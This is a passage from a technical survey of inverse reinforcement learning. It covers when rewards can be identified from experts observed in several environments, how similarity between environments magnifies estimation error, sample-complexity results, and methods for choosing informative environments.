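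Picking a teacher at random and copying that teacher's policy then works fairly well. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the expected loss under the underlying reward is at most proportional to dσ. Some standard IRL methods achieve nearly the same result when run on all the teachers' demonstrations together, because they match the average features of the observed behaviour.

Finding the best policy can be impossible even with infinitely many teachers. The proof uses one state and three actions. One action is moderately good on two features, and each of the others is very good on one feature and slightly bad on the other. If the underlying weights are equal, the balanced action is best, but the noise makes many teachers prefer one of the specialised actions. With suitable numbers, exactly a third of the teachers choose each action. The proof then adds two more features, arranged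 in the same way but with the roles of the actions exchanged. This gives a second set of underlying weights for which a different action is best, but a third of the teachers still choose each action. Both cases produce the same distribution of choices, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

This impossibility depends on the teachers being exactly optimal. Suppose instead that they are entropy-regularised with a known temperature λ, that their rewards average to the underlying reward, and that the observer knows each teacher's policy. Teacher i, with policy π_i, then has reward r_i = λ log π_i + Dv_i. Averaging over many teachers in one environment gives the underlying reward as λ times the average of log π_i, plus an element of the shaping subspace. With two groups of such teachers, one in each of two environments that satisfy the rank condition, the observer could recover the underlying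 reward up to a constant. The observer would have to keep the teachers' records separate, because pooling them gives the average policy, whose logarithm generally differs from the average of the individual logarithms.

Pooling helps in a different way when the aim is to recover each person's own reward. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) study many agents with different rewards in one environment, such as commuters who differ in how much they mind crowding. They assume that each agent's log-policy combines the same few patterns in different proportions. One commuter's behaviour then helps predict what another would do at a station the second never visits. Pooling fills gaps in the records but does not remove the shaping ambiguity. Tran, Wan and colleagues get a unique reward for each agent by fixing a weighted average of the rewards in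 every state, as Hao and colleagues do, which poses the same risk to forecasts.

The problem is harder when the agents act together and care about one another. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) gives each agent an intrinsic reward and an altruism level. An agent's effective reward is its own intrinsic reward plus its altruism level times the average intrinsic reward of the other members of its group. An agent with a level of 0 is selfish, one with a level of 1 gives the others' average the same weight as its own reward, and one with a negative level wants the others to do badly. An agent could then take the same action because it likes the outcome or because it wants to help another member of its group.

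With one group, the observer can recover intrinsic rewards only up to potential shaping, even if the observer knows the altruism levels. Seeing an agent in a second group can help, because the other members' choices affect what happens next, so changing the members changes the transition probabilities the agent faces. Villin and Dimitrakakis state that the observer can recover all altruism levels exactly and all intrinsic rewards up to a constant if the observer sees every agent in two groups and the transition probabilities in each pair of groups satisfy the rank condition. Adding one agent to a single group is enough to form these groups. The theorem assumes that all agents have the same known temperature, know one another's intrinsic rewards, and are equally altruistic towards everyone.

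The theorem also needs two exceptions. If the intrinsic rewards are all constant, altruism has no effect on behaviour, so the observer cannot measure it. If every agent has an altruism level of −1, we can add any function of the state to all the intrinsic rewards without changing any group's behaviour. Each agent gains the function's value through its own reward and loses the same amount through the others' average. The rank condition concerns only transitions, so it does not exclude these cases.

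Villin and Dimitrakakis's experiments suggest that varied groups are useful in less extreme cases. In a simulated kitchen, three slightly antisocial chefs worked in pairs. Spreading 1,000 recorded runs over all three pairs instead of one reduced the error in the altruism levels from 0.076 to 0.008 and the error in the intrinsic rewards from 0.225 to 0.016, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. The researchers then used the inferred rewards to build an artificial partner with any chosen level of altruism. A more altruistic partner made the remaining chef better off when the rewards came from their method. When the rewards came from an earlier method that observed only one pair, raising the partner's altruism did not help the chef and sometimes did harm, because the partner acted on preferences that the chef did not have.

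## Finite data and environments that are too similar

As two environments become more alike, small errors in the estimated policies and transition probabilities cause gradually larger errors in the recovered reward. The rank condition doesn't capture this because it is either satisfied or not. Two environments can satisfy it and still be so similar that no realistic amount of data would be enough to recover the reward.

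### How similarity magnifies errors

In environment 2 of the two-state example, going fails half the time. Suppose that it fails with probability f instead, so that f = 0 would give environment 1. Every positive f satisfies the rank condition, and the earlier calculation becomes

r(2,stay) − r(1,stay) = ln( π₁(stay|2) / π₁(stay|1) ) + B/f

where B depends only on f and on how the two policies differ:

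B = ln( π₁(go|1) / π₂(go|1) ) + (2 − f) ln( π₂(stay|1) / π₁(stay|1) ) − (1 − f) ln( π₂(stay|2) / π₁(stay|2) )

As f shrinks, the experts behave more alike, and B shrinks too. The observer then divides B by f, which multiplies any error in B by 1/f. A problem that magnifies errors in this way is called ill-conditioned.

The table shows the effect of errors in one probability, π₂(stay|1), when the observer knows everything else exactly. The middle column gives the error in the inferred reward difference, whose true value is 1.79, if the estimate of this probability is wrong by 0.001. The last column gives the number of times the second expert must visit state 1 to reduce the standard error of the reward difference to 0.1.

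| Chance that going fails | Error in the reward difference | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.011 | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.076 | 120,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 14 million |

The rank is 3 in every row.

### Testing the rank with estimated transitions

If the observer also has to estimate the transition probabilities, even the rank is unreliable. Rolland and colleagues warn that it is very sensitive to small perturbations. Sampling noise tends to raise it, which makes the observer too optimistic about whether the reward can be identified.

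In the two-state example with a coin, the true rank is 5, and the condition requires 7. In a finite record, the coin will land heads slightly more often after some choices than after others, by chance. An observer who puts these frequencies into the matrix will almost always find a rank of 7, and will wrongly conclude that the experts' behaviour reveals whether they like heads.

Rolland and colleagues give a test that avoids this mistake. It uses singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches certain perpendicular directions. The rank of a matrix is the number of nonzero singular values. One singular value of [D₁ D₂] is always zero because of the constants, so the rank condition holds exactly when the second smallest is positive.

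Suppose that every estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, meaning that their difference stretches no vector by a factor of more than ε. Let σ₂ be the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix. The true environments satisfy the rank condition if

σ₂ > ε √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂)

This holds because changing a matrix moves each singular value by at most the largest factor by which the change stretches any vector. Here the change has 2|A| blocks, each stretching vectors by a factor of at most ε max(γ₁, γ₂), and their combined factor is at most the right-hand side. If σ₂ exceeds that amount, the true value cannot be zero. σ₂ must be a singular value, although the paper calls it an eigenvalue. The matrix has |S||A| rows and 2|S| columns, so it has eigenvalues only when there are two actions, and even then the argument relies on singular values.

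With two actions and a discount factor of 1/2, the right-hand side is ε. In the two-state example, σ₂ is 0.129 when going fails half the time and 0.0022 when it fails once in a hundred times. Rolland and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε², whereas an earlier bound would have given 1/ε⁴. Confirming the rank condition therefore takes over 3,000 times as many samples in the second case as in the first.

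The test can't wrongly approve the example with the coin as long as ε bounds the error. But it can reject environments that satisfy the condition. It also covers only errors in the transitions, so an observer whose environments pass may still have policy estimates that are too rough to be useful.

### A reward with the wrong sign

In their 2024 paper on transfer, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a case in which the rank condition holds but an observer can still infer the exact opposite of the true reward. The case has two states, good and bad, and two actions, a and b. The experts receive a reward of 1 for each period in the good state and 0 for each period in the bad state, whichever action they take. The temperature is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9.

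For the first expert, the next state is bad with probability 3/4 under either action. For the second expert, it is bad with probability 1/4, except that taking action a in the bad state raises the probability to 1/4 + β.

The negated reward, −1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one, fits the first expert perfectly, because an expert who cannot influence the state chooses both actions equally often under either reward. The second expert has a reason to avoid action a in the bad state, but only a weak one when β is small. At β = 0.01, this expert takes action a there with probability 0.498, while under the negated reward the probability would be 0.502. The observer would need about 200,000 visits to the bad state for that gap to reach four standard errors.

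The rank condition holds for every β above zero, so an observer who knows the experts' policies exactly would reject the negated reward. But an algorithm that uses estimated policies and looks for a reward under which both experts are nearly optimal may well accept it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the second expert's loss under the negated reward is at most proportional to β. The actual loss is smaller, roughly 1.1β², which is a discounted total of about 0.0001 at β = 0.01.

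The mistake causes a large loss in a third environment, where action a in the bad state keeps the agent there and every other choice leads to the good state. (The paper prints this environment with the two states exchanged in the condition for action a; the version here reproduces the reported loss.) An expert with the true reward leaves the bad state with probability 0.79 in each period, while an agent trained on the negated reward stays with probability 0.96. If that agent starts in the bad state, it loses 9.6 of a possible 15.5, including the entropy bonus. It loses nothing if it starts in the good state, which it cannot leave, so the average loss over the two starting states is 4.81.

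### Angles between environments

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of how far apart two shaping subspaces are. With two states, each shaping subspace is a plane, and both planes contain the line of constant rewards. The rank condition requires only that the planes differ, but estimation depends on the size of the angle between them.

In higher dimensions, several angles, called principal angles, are needed instead of one. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen, until no directions are left. Two environments with |S| states have |S| principal angles, in increasing order. To compute them, one takes a set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans each subspace and forms the matrix of inner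 products between the two sets. The singular values of this matrix are the cosines of the angles.

The first angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constants. The second angle is positive exactly when the rank condition holds. In the wrong-sign example, the second angle is about 0.37 degrees at β = 0.01 and rises to 36 degrees at β = 0.75, the largest value possible. In the two-state example used throughout, it is 8.1 degrees when going fails half the time and 0.12 degrees when going fails once in a hundred attempts.

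Comparing the transition probabilities directly would be misleading. In the wrong-sign example, the first expert lands in the bad state three times as often as the second, so their environments look very different even when β is zero and neither expert can influence the state. Every angle between the environments is zero in that case, because a difference in luck provides no information about what the experts want.

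The converse does hold: similar transition probabilities imply small angles. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the sine of the largest angle is at most

(γ / (1 − γ)) √(|S|/|A|) ‖P − P'‖

where ‖P − P'‖ is the largest stretch of the difference between the transition matrices, stacked over actions. For 100 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the factor in front is 45, so this guarantees a small angle only when the environments are nearly identical.

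### From fitting error to transfer error

Suppose the observer has found a reward under which each of two experts loses at most e, where the loss includes the entropy term. How badly could an agent trained on that reward perform in a different environment?

The proof first bounds loss in terms of distance. Let d be the distance between two rewards in some environment, after removing the part of their difference that is potential shaping there. If an agent is optimal for one reward, its loss under the other is between c d² and C d², where c and C are constants that depend on the problem. So if the loss in environment 1 is at most e, the recovered reward is within √(e/c) of the set r + U₁. The same bound on the loss for the second expert means it is also within that distance of r + U₂.

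In the picture of the book, the reward lies in a thin layer around each page. When the book is wide open, the layers overlap only close to the spine. When it is nearly closed, they overlap far out along the pages, up to a distance of √(e/c) / sin(θ₂/2) from the spine, where θ₂ is the second principal angle. Distance from the spine is the error in the reward, ignoring constants. Applying the upper half of the link in the new environment gives the theorem:

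loss in any new environment ≤ (C/c) · e / sin²(θ₂/2)

This result holds for any transition probabilities, as long as the discount factor is unchanged. It requires a steep regulariser, such as entropy, and every policy must spend at least a minimum share of discounted time in every state. When e = 0 and the angle is positive, it gives exact transfer, as the rank condition does.

As the angle shrinks, 1/sin²(θ₂/2) rises sharply, from about 200 for the two-state pair at 8.1 degrees to about a million for the pair at 0.12 degrees.

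With more than two experts, the theorem applies to the pair with the largest second angle. This can waste a lot of information. For example, in the three-state environment where three discount factors identify the reward but no two do, every pair has a second angle of zero, so analyzing pairs gives no guarantee.

The second theorem concerns a reward recovered from a single expert. Exact transfer from one environment to another requires identical shaping subspaces, but if some loss is acceptable, nearly identical ones will do:

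loss in the new environment ≤ 4C · max( e/c, R² sin²(θ_max) )

Here θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old environment and the new one, and R is the greatest distance between any two rewards that the observer considers possible. More data reduces the first term in the maximum but not the second.

A second expert helps the observer when the second angle between the two experts' subspaces is large, because even their closest non-constant directions are then well separated. If the largest angle is small, no direction is well separated, and a reward learned from one expert can safely be used in the other's environment. Environments so similar that a second expert is nearly useless therefore make the first expert's reward safe to reuse. For example, an observer who has seen only environment 1 and uses the log-policy reward predicts that the expert stays in state 1 with probability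 0.300 in any new environment. The correct probability is 0.301 if going fails 1% of the time and 0.375 if it fails half the time.

### How large the constants are

The ratio C/c in the first theorem can be astronomically large. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an explicit bound for entropy, which contains the factors

|A|^(2+H) · exp(2 r_max H/λ)

where H = 1/(1 − γ) and r_max is the largest absolute reward. For a problem the size of the wrong-sign example, with rewards between −1 and 1, the full bound on C/c is about 10¹⁸. Halving the temperature multiplies it by roughly another billion.

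When an expert is nearly deterministic, the observer can be badly wrong about the reward of an action the expert rarely takes and still fit the expert's behaviour almost as well, because the fitting error weights each action by how often the expert takes it. A new environment may make that action attractive, and the error in its reward then has its full effect.

Other forms of randomness give smaller bounds. Under the Tsallis entropy of order 1/2, which is steep, the probability of a bad action falls only polynomially as its disadvantage grows. The corresponding bound no longer contains an exponential, but at about 2 × 10¹² it is still far too large to be useful in practice.

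These are worst-case bounds, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether they are tight. The wrong-sign example suggests they can be extremely loose. At β = 0.01, the loss grows by a factor of about 43,000, from 0.00011 for the second expert to 4.81 in the third environment. The angle term 1/sin²(θ₂/2) is about 98,000 there, which is more than enough to explain the failure by itself.

### How many demonstrations a small fitting error takes

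Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour find a reward that fits several experts by minimising the sum of the experts' losses. Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary reward and computes the optimal policy for it in each expert's environment. It then raises the reward of the state-action pairs that the experts visit more often than these policies do, lowers the reward of the others, and repeats. It outputs the average of the rewards from all iterations.

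With K experts, the algorithm brings every expert's loss below e with high probability if the observer has on the order of K/e² demonstrations from each expert and runs it for on the order of K²/e² rounds. The constants are large. For two experts, 36 states and four actions, guaranteeing a loss of 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 25 million demonstrations per expert, on a scale where the absolute rewards sum to at most 1. If the experts are not quite optimal for the shared reward, their shortfall adds an error that more data cannot remove.

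Combined with the first theorem, this means that if the second angle halves, the observer must cut the fitting error to a quarter to keep the guaranteed transfer loss fixed, which takes 16 times as many demonstrations.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the role of the angle on a six-by-six grid with wind. The wind direction is fixed in each environment, whereas in Rolland and colleagues' windy grid it is part of the state. The agent moves to its chosen square, and then with probability β the wind pushes it one square. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength, with β set to 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. Each expert supplied between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations of 100 steps. They used ten random rewards for each setting, each of which gave +1 or −1 to ten state-action pairs.

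They then trained agents on the recovered rewards in two new environments. The first had a south wind at full strength. The second had no wind but had rotated controls, so that "right" moved the agent down and "up" moved it right. With stronger wind, the second angle was larger, the recovered rewards were more accurate, and the losses in both new environments were smaller. The improvement was greater with the rotated controls, probably because actions mostly keep their usual effects in a south wind.

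When the angle was small, the recovered reward depended heavily on the algorithm's random starting reward, as we would expect if many very different rewards fit almost equally well. An observer can easily check for this warning sign by running the algorithm from several starting rewards and comparing the results. The experiments also needed very many demonstrations even in favourable cases, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute to overfitting. They suggest restricting the reward to fewer dimensions.

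### Faster rates, and what they measure

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) improve the rate at which the fitting error shrinks from 1/√n to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Their theorem requires the demonstrations to be independent, complete runs by an entropy-regularised expert over a fixed number of periods. The expert's reward is modelled as a weighted sum of known features. If the true reward is outside this class, the estimate approaches the best available approximation.

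The improvement comes from the shape of the fitting loss. Near its minimum, the loss rises roughly with the square of the error in the weights, so an error of order 1/√n in the weights raises the loss by only order 1/n. Much of the proof shows that the curvature of the loss changes slowly enough for this to hold with finite data, once n passes a threshold.

For deterministic transitions, the paper also proves that no method can do better than a squared error proportional to λd/n. This lower bound matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors. With random transitions, the upper bound can be larger, and it is unknown whether any method is both statistically optimal and fast to compute.

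However, the squared error in this theorem is weighted by the curvature of the loss, so mistakes count for more in directions where the expert's behaviour would change more. To bound the ordinary squared error in the weights, the observer has to divide by the smallest curvature, which the theorem assumes is positive but which may be tiny. A combination of features that is almost potential shaping has almost no curvature. Adding the losses of several experts also adds their curvatures, but a direction that is nearly flat for every expert remains nearly flat in the sum.

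Fast rates still reduce the extra data needed when environments are similar. If the fitting error for two experts also falls as 1/n, offsetting a halving of the second angle takes four times as many demonstrations instead of 16. The two-state example follows this scaling. Reducing the chance of failure from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the angle about ten times smaller and the required number of visits about a hundred times larger.

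The 1/N rate that Belomestny and colleagues prove for the compatible reward with the smallest weighted average square does not require independent runs, only one long record of a single expert. If D parameters describe the class of candidate policies and the class contains the expert's policy, the squared error of the reward is of order

λ² D τ/N

up to logarithmic factors in N and a factor that depends on the smallest action probability. N is the number of observations, and τ is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the expert's situation no longer depends on where it started. A record of a million steps with a mixing time of 100 is thus worth about as much as 10,000 independent observations. The theorem requires the record to mix at this rate from every starting point, and every candidate policy to give each action at least some minimum probability α.

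The bound depends on α only through powers of log(1/α), which grow polynomially as the temperature falls. It avoids the exponential constants above because it gives little weight to errors about actions the expert rarely takes, but transfer to an arbitrary environment may depend on those errors.

For continuous states, the rate depends on how smooth the expert's Q function is. In d dimensions and with smoothness b, the squared error falls as N^(−2b/(2b+d)), up to logarithmic factors. A lower bound with the same exponent holds for a family of rewards whose potential shaping is fixed and known. With b = 1 and d = 4, the exponent is −1/3, so halving the squared error takes eight times as much data.

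### Estimating for a particular new environment

An observer who knows where the reward will be used can account for that when estimating it. Hao and colleagues study this with independent transitions sampled from one source environment, where the expert acts, and one target environment. As described earlier, they select one compatible reward by fixing its average in every state under a chosen policy. Their main analysis treats the expert's policy as known, so the errors come from the sampled transitions. An extension covers an estimated policy.

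The modular estimator recovers the source reward first, then treats it as correct and solves for the best behaviour in the target, so any error in the first step passes directly into the second. The coupled estimator solves the source and target equations together. It weights each source equation by how much violating it would affect the target, which cancels the leading effect of errors in the source solution. The two estimators give the same answer with unlimited data. With finite data, both have sampling error in the transitions of the two environments, but only the modular one also has the direct error from the source solution.

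Hao and colleagues prove bounds for both that hold with high probability when the observer searches over finite classes of candidate functions. They then convert these into bounds on the loss of the resulting policy. Results from a simulator of sepsis treatment support the comparison.

Both methods need each sample to cover the situations that matter in its own environment, but the coupled estimator also needs the source sample to cover the states and actions that the best policy would reach in the target. For example, if cars on the coast often break down, the inland records have to include enough broken-down cars. The weights in the coupled equations can grow in proportion to 1/((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)), which is 100 when both discount factors are 0.9, and they grow further where coverage is thin.

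## Choosing which environments to observe

An observer who chooses the environments can learn much more than one limited to existing records. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study an experimenter who can set any transition probabilities and watch an exactly optimal expert whose reward depends only on the state. They prove that O(log(d/ε)) environments are enough to recover the reward to accuracy ε, where d is the number of states and O means "at most proportional to". The expert's behavior doesn't reveal the reward's scale or any constant added to it, so they set the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1.

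The experimenter first finds the states with the highest and lowest rewards. To do this, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the expert either stay in each state or switch to its partner. If the expert stays in a state, that state's reward is at least as high as its partner's. One experiment compares all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the highest reward, so log₂ d experiments find the best state and another log₂ d find the worst.

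The experimenter then measures every other state against the best and worst states, which become traps that the expert cannot leave. In each remaining state, one action stays and the other is a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The gamble is worth 1 − α per period, so the state's own reward is at most 1 − α if the expert gambles and at least 1 − α if the expert stays. The next experiment sets α to the midpoint of the remaining range. Each state has its own α, so every experiment narrows the range for all the states at once. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, the procedure takes about 20 experiments. The experimenter doesn't need to know the discount factor, because both options last forever and discounting affects them equally.

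In each experiment, an exactly optimal expert with two actions reveals only which action it chooses in each state, so the number of experiments has to grow as the required accuracy increases. An entropy-regularised expert reveals its action probabilities, so two suitable environments are enough if the observer knows the policies exactly.

### Tasks chosen by the learner or by an adversary

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) uses a different method, in which each task has a known reward that the person adds to an unknown reward of their own. A learner who can choose the task rewards needs only one set of transitions. In every state, the person can stay or move to a reference state where the total reward is zero. If they stay, their own reward in that state plus the task reward is at least zero. By repeatedly halving the range of possible values, the learner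 finds the person's reward in every state to accuracy ε after O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations, however many states there are. The reference state makes the search for the best and worst states unnecessary, and the learner also recovers the scale because the task reward has known units.

Amin and colleagues also study a learner that cannot choose its tasks. An adversary picks each task, the learner proposes a policy, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal loses more than ε. Each proposal that prompts a demonstration counts as a mistake. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains the true reward and acts on the reward at its centre. Each demonstration shows which side of a plane through the centre the true reward lies on, so the learner discards the other half and draws a smaller ellipsoid around the rest. With d unknown rewards, the ellipsoid's volume falls by a factor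 of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))) each time. Rewards within ε/2 of the true one are never discarded, which limits how far the ellipsoid can shrink, and they prove that the learner makes at most O(d² log(d/ε)) mistakes. For ten unknown rewards and a tolerance of 0.1, their explicit bound is about 1,065 mistakes. They also prove that an adversary can force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε).

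This bound concerns transfer, not identification. If an adversary sets the same task every time, the learner cannot identify the reward, but it can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes.

### Choosing from a fixed list

Few experimenters can set arbitrary transition probabilities. In Amin and Singh's maze, for example, the experimenter can add walls but cannot make one move carry the agent from a bottom corner to a top corner. Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for choosing from a fixed list of environments. For each environment, the experimenter calculates how much of the feasible reward set's volume the expert's least informative response would remove, then picks the environment where this amount is largest.

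The greedy rule works well because an environment never removes more volume later in the process than it would have removed earlier. If the best strategy can guarantee removing a volume V with n experiments, the greedy rule removes at least V − ε after n ln(V/ε) experiments.

They tested an approximate version of the greedy rule, which compared ten sampled mazes in each round, on ten-by-ten grids. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's reward was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The greedy rule reached 0.97 after 16 mazes. Even the best of 100 mazes, used alone, left an error above 5.

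For entropy-regularised experts the calculation is easier. The ambiguity does not depend on what the experts do, so an observer can plan the collection before recording anyone:

1. Compute the shaping subspace of every available environment and choose one environment to start with.
2. For each remaining environment, compute the dimension of the ambiguity it would leave, using the rank formula, and add the environment that leaves the least. If several tie, add the one at the largest angle to the ambiguity that remains.
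3. Stop when only the constants are left, or when no environment reduces the dimension any further.
4. Record demonstrations in the chosen environments, and add more only to reduce noise.

The procedure cannot stop too early. If no single environment reduces the remaining ambiguity, then every shaping subspace on the list contains all of it, and so does their intersection, so observing every environment on the list would not help either. The procedure may choose more environments than necessary, but a standard result on greedy covering limits the excess to a logarithmic factor. If some ambiguity remains, the transfer condition shows whether it matters for the environment the observer cares about.

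### The first steps on the two-state example

Suppose the observer starts with environment 2, where going fails half the time. Its shaping subspace has two dimensions, the constants and one other. The observer can add one of four environments with the same discount factor:

- Environment 1, where going always works.
- A slippery environment, where staying fails with probability 0.2 and going works with probability 0.9.
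- A locked environment, where neither action changes the state.
- A reversed environment, where the action "stay" always switches the state and "go" never does, although each action keeps its old reward.

The table shows what each would contribute. The last column gives the number of visits to each state needed to reduce the standard error of r(2,stay) − r(1,stay) to 0.1, assuming the observer already knows the policy in environment 2 exactly.

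| Added environment | Dimensions left | Second angle | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 1 | 8.1° | 3,900 |
| Slippery | 2 | 0° | No number is enough |
| Locked | 1 | 18.4° | 820 |
| Reversed | 1 | 45° | 190 |

Both actions have different effects in the slippery environment than in environment 2, but the two environments have the same shaping subspace, so an expert follows the same policy in both, whatever its reward. With the reward in our example, the expert stays in state 1 with probability 3/8 and in state 2 with probability 9/16, as before. An observer who chose the slippery environment because its transitions looked new would learn nothing new about the reward, however long they watched.

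The other three all complete the identification, so dimension alone is not enough to choose between them. Judged by angle, the reversed environment is the best choice, and it needs about a twentieth of the visits that environment 1 needs. The locked environment is also better than environment 1, even though the expert's actions there have no effect on the state. The expert's choices therefore depend only on immediate rewards, as they would with a discount factor of zero.

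The observer can compute the dimensions and angles in advance, but the visits needed depend on the expert's behavior, which depends on the unknown reward. Methods designed to reduce the number of demonstrations therefore usually choose environments one at a time and update the reward estimate between choices.

### Designing environments around likely mistakes

The dimension counts every ambiguity equally, but some ambiguities may never affect a decision. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments according to how much the remaining uncertainty could cost. Their observer keeps a probability distribution over rewards, updated after each demonstration. The Bayesian regret of a policy in an environment is its average loss over this distribution, compared with the best policy for each reward. The observer finds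 the policy with the lowest regret in each environment, then asks the expert to demonstrate in the environment where even this policy has the highest regret:

max over environments, min over policies, of E[loss]

For example, suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be in the left or the right room, and the agent can enter only one. Every policy has an average regret of at least 0.5, so a demonstration here would be useful. If a wall blocks the right room, entering the left one is the best policy wherever the prize is, so its regret is zero.

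When the highest regret among the listed environments reaches zero, the average of the remaining rewards gives an optimal policy in all of them. The observer can then stop, even if the reward is still ambiguous. The rule also avoids environments where every policy does equally badly, since regret there is close to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues count this as an advantage because the expert can usually complete the task in the environments the rule selects.

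The drawback of this method is that it requires a lot of computation. Villin and colleagues estimate that choosing the environment for round k requires solving a number of reinforcement learning problems proportional to k times the number of environments. With 100 environments, that is roughly 5,000 problems in the fiftieth round. If the designer can set the transitions in each state independently, a modified form of value iteration makes the search much faster. The Bayesian version is practical only for small tabular problems, but a second version, built on adversarial IRL, handles large or continuous ones.

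*AMBER* (Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues, 2024) takes an information-theoretic approach. According to Villin and colleagues, it maximises the entropy of the expert's behaviour, so it tends to select environments where the expert's actions are hardest for the observer to predict. This entropy is a good measure of information for a deterministic expert, whose actions are unpredictable only because the observer doesn't know the reward. An entropy-regularised expert also acts randomly, and that randomness reveals nothing about the reward. To correct for it, the observer would have to subtract the entropy that would remain if the reward were known, which gives the expected information gain. Nitschke and colleagues report that their algorithm finds informative environments efficiently and improves reward learning. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues has no theorem on how many demonstrations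 it needs.

### Curvature as information

Villin and colleagues provide such a theorem. They assume an entropy-regularised expert with a known temperature, a fixed number of periods, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. They measure how informative an environment is by the curvature of the expert's optimal value as a function of the reward.

Suppose we change the reward by t times some function x of the state and action. If x is potential shaping, x = Dw, the value from a starting state s changes by exactly t·w(s). This is a straight line, so the curvature is zero. For other changes, the expert adjusts its behaviour to take advantage of the new reward, and the value curves upwards. More adjustment means more curvature, and fewer demonstrations are then enough to measure the reward in that direction. The curvature is

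(1/λ) E[ ( Σ_t A_x(s_t, a_t) )² ]

where A_x(s,a) is the expected future total of x after taking action a in state s, minus the same total averaged over the expert's choices in s. An observer can estimate this by simulating the expert's policy for a given reward.

The visit counts in the table for the two-state example come from the discounted version of this calculation. Environment 2 leaves one direction undetermined besides the constants. If this direction is scaled so that one unit changes r(2,stay) − r(1,stay) by 1, one visit to each state provides 0.026 units of information about it in environment 1, 0.12 in the locked environment, 0.52 in the reversed one and none in the slippery one. At a temperature of 1, the standard error is one divided by the square root of the total information, so a standard error of 0.1 requires 100 units.

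When there are many directions, an environment's value depends on how much it adds relative to what the observer already has. Villin and colleagues define an environment's information gain as the largest ratio, over all directions, of its curvature to the total curvature collected so far. Suppose the observer has collected 100 units of curvature in one direction and 4 in another. An environment that adds 10 units in the first direction has a gain of 0.1, while one that adds 2 units in the second has a gain of 0.5 and is the better choice.

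An environment's information gain also bounds the loss from using the current reward estimate there. Once the estimate is reasonably accurate, the loss in any listed environment is at most its gain times a factor that grows only logarithmically with the number of demonstrations. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the environment with the largest gain, and a demonstration there lowers the gain of that environment and of every other environment that depends on the same directions.

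However, the curvature depends on the true reward, so a poor early estimate could lead the algorithm to choose the wrong environments. The algorithm therefore starts with a round-robin warm-up, in which the expert demonstrates in each environment in turn. The warm-up ends when the observer has enough information in every direction that at least one listed environment reveals. After that, the algorithm repeatedly picks the environment with the largest estimated gain, observes the expert there and updates the reward estimate.

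### An error rate that does not depend on the length of the list

If the warm-up takes at most half of the budget, the largest loss in any listed environment is at most of the order

d_* d_U / N

up to logarithmic factors, where N is the total number of demonstrations. Here d_U is the number of independent reward directions that the listed environments reveal between them. The factor d_* equals λd_U when transitions are deterministic and can be larger when they are random. The number of environments does not appear in this rate, though a longer list can make the warm-up longer.

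If the observer uses round-robin throughout, the same analysis gives a bound with the number of environments in place of d_U. If only one of 1,000 environments is informative, round-robin takes 99.9 per cent of its demonstrations from the others. Both results are upper bounds, though, and the one for active selection is lower only if there are more environments than directions. In the experiments below, the rewards have 100 or 245 parameters and the lists have 10 or 100 environments, so the theory probably doesn't predict the advantage that active selection showed.

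Collecting several demonstrations per round can avoid rebuilding an environment for each one. For a fixed total number of demonstrations, the bound stays the same with batches of up to d_*H²/λ, where H is the number of periods in each demonstration. With ten directions and ten periods, the batch size limit is at least 1,000.

Bias from reward directions that no listed environment reveals adds to this loss in an environment that is not on the list. The observer can reduce that bias only by adding an environment that reveals those directions, which is a reason to compute the ambiguity of the whole list before recording any experts.

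### Tests on random environments

Villin and colleagues generated lists of 10 environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions, and used principal angles to control how similar the environments were. When all the environments on a list provided the same information, every selection method performed about equally well. The table gives the worst loss in 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100. It covers lists whose environments differed from one another to a similar degree, and uneven lists, where some environments were much more isolated than others.

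| Selection method | Evenly varied list | Uneven list |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then information gain | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Most of the improvement on the evenly varied lists comes from using more than one environment, and their order hardly matters. Selection matters much more on the uneven lists, where active selection mostly chose the most isolated environment and those whose rewards transferred well to the rest of the list. Round-robin did little better than copying the expert's policy from one environment, which scored 20.01.

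The warm-up was unnecessary in these tests. On the uneven lists, spending a third of the budget on it raised the worst loss within the list by about 15 per cent compared with no warm-up, and using round-robin for the whole budget roughly tripled that loss. Villin and colleagues suggest that the active rule may cover unexplored directions first even without a warm-up. They describe the warm-up as a low-overhead safeguard against poor early estimates, and an observer with few demonstrations could reasonably keep it short.

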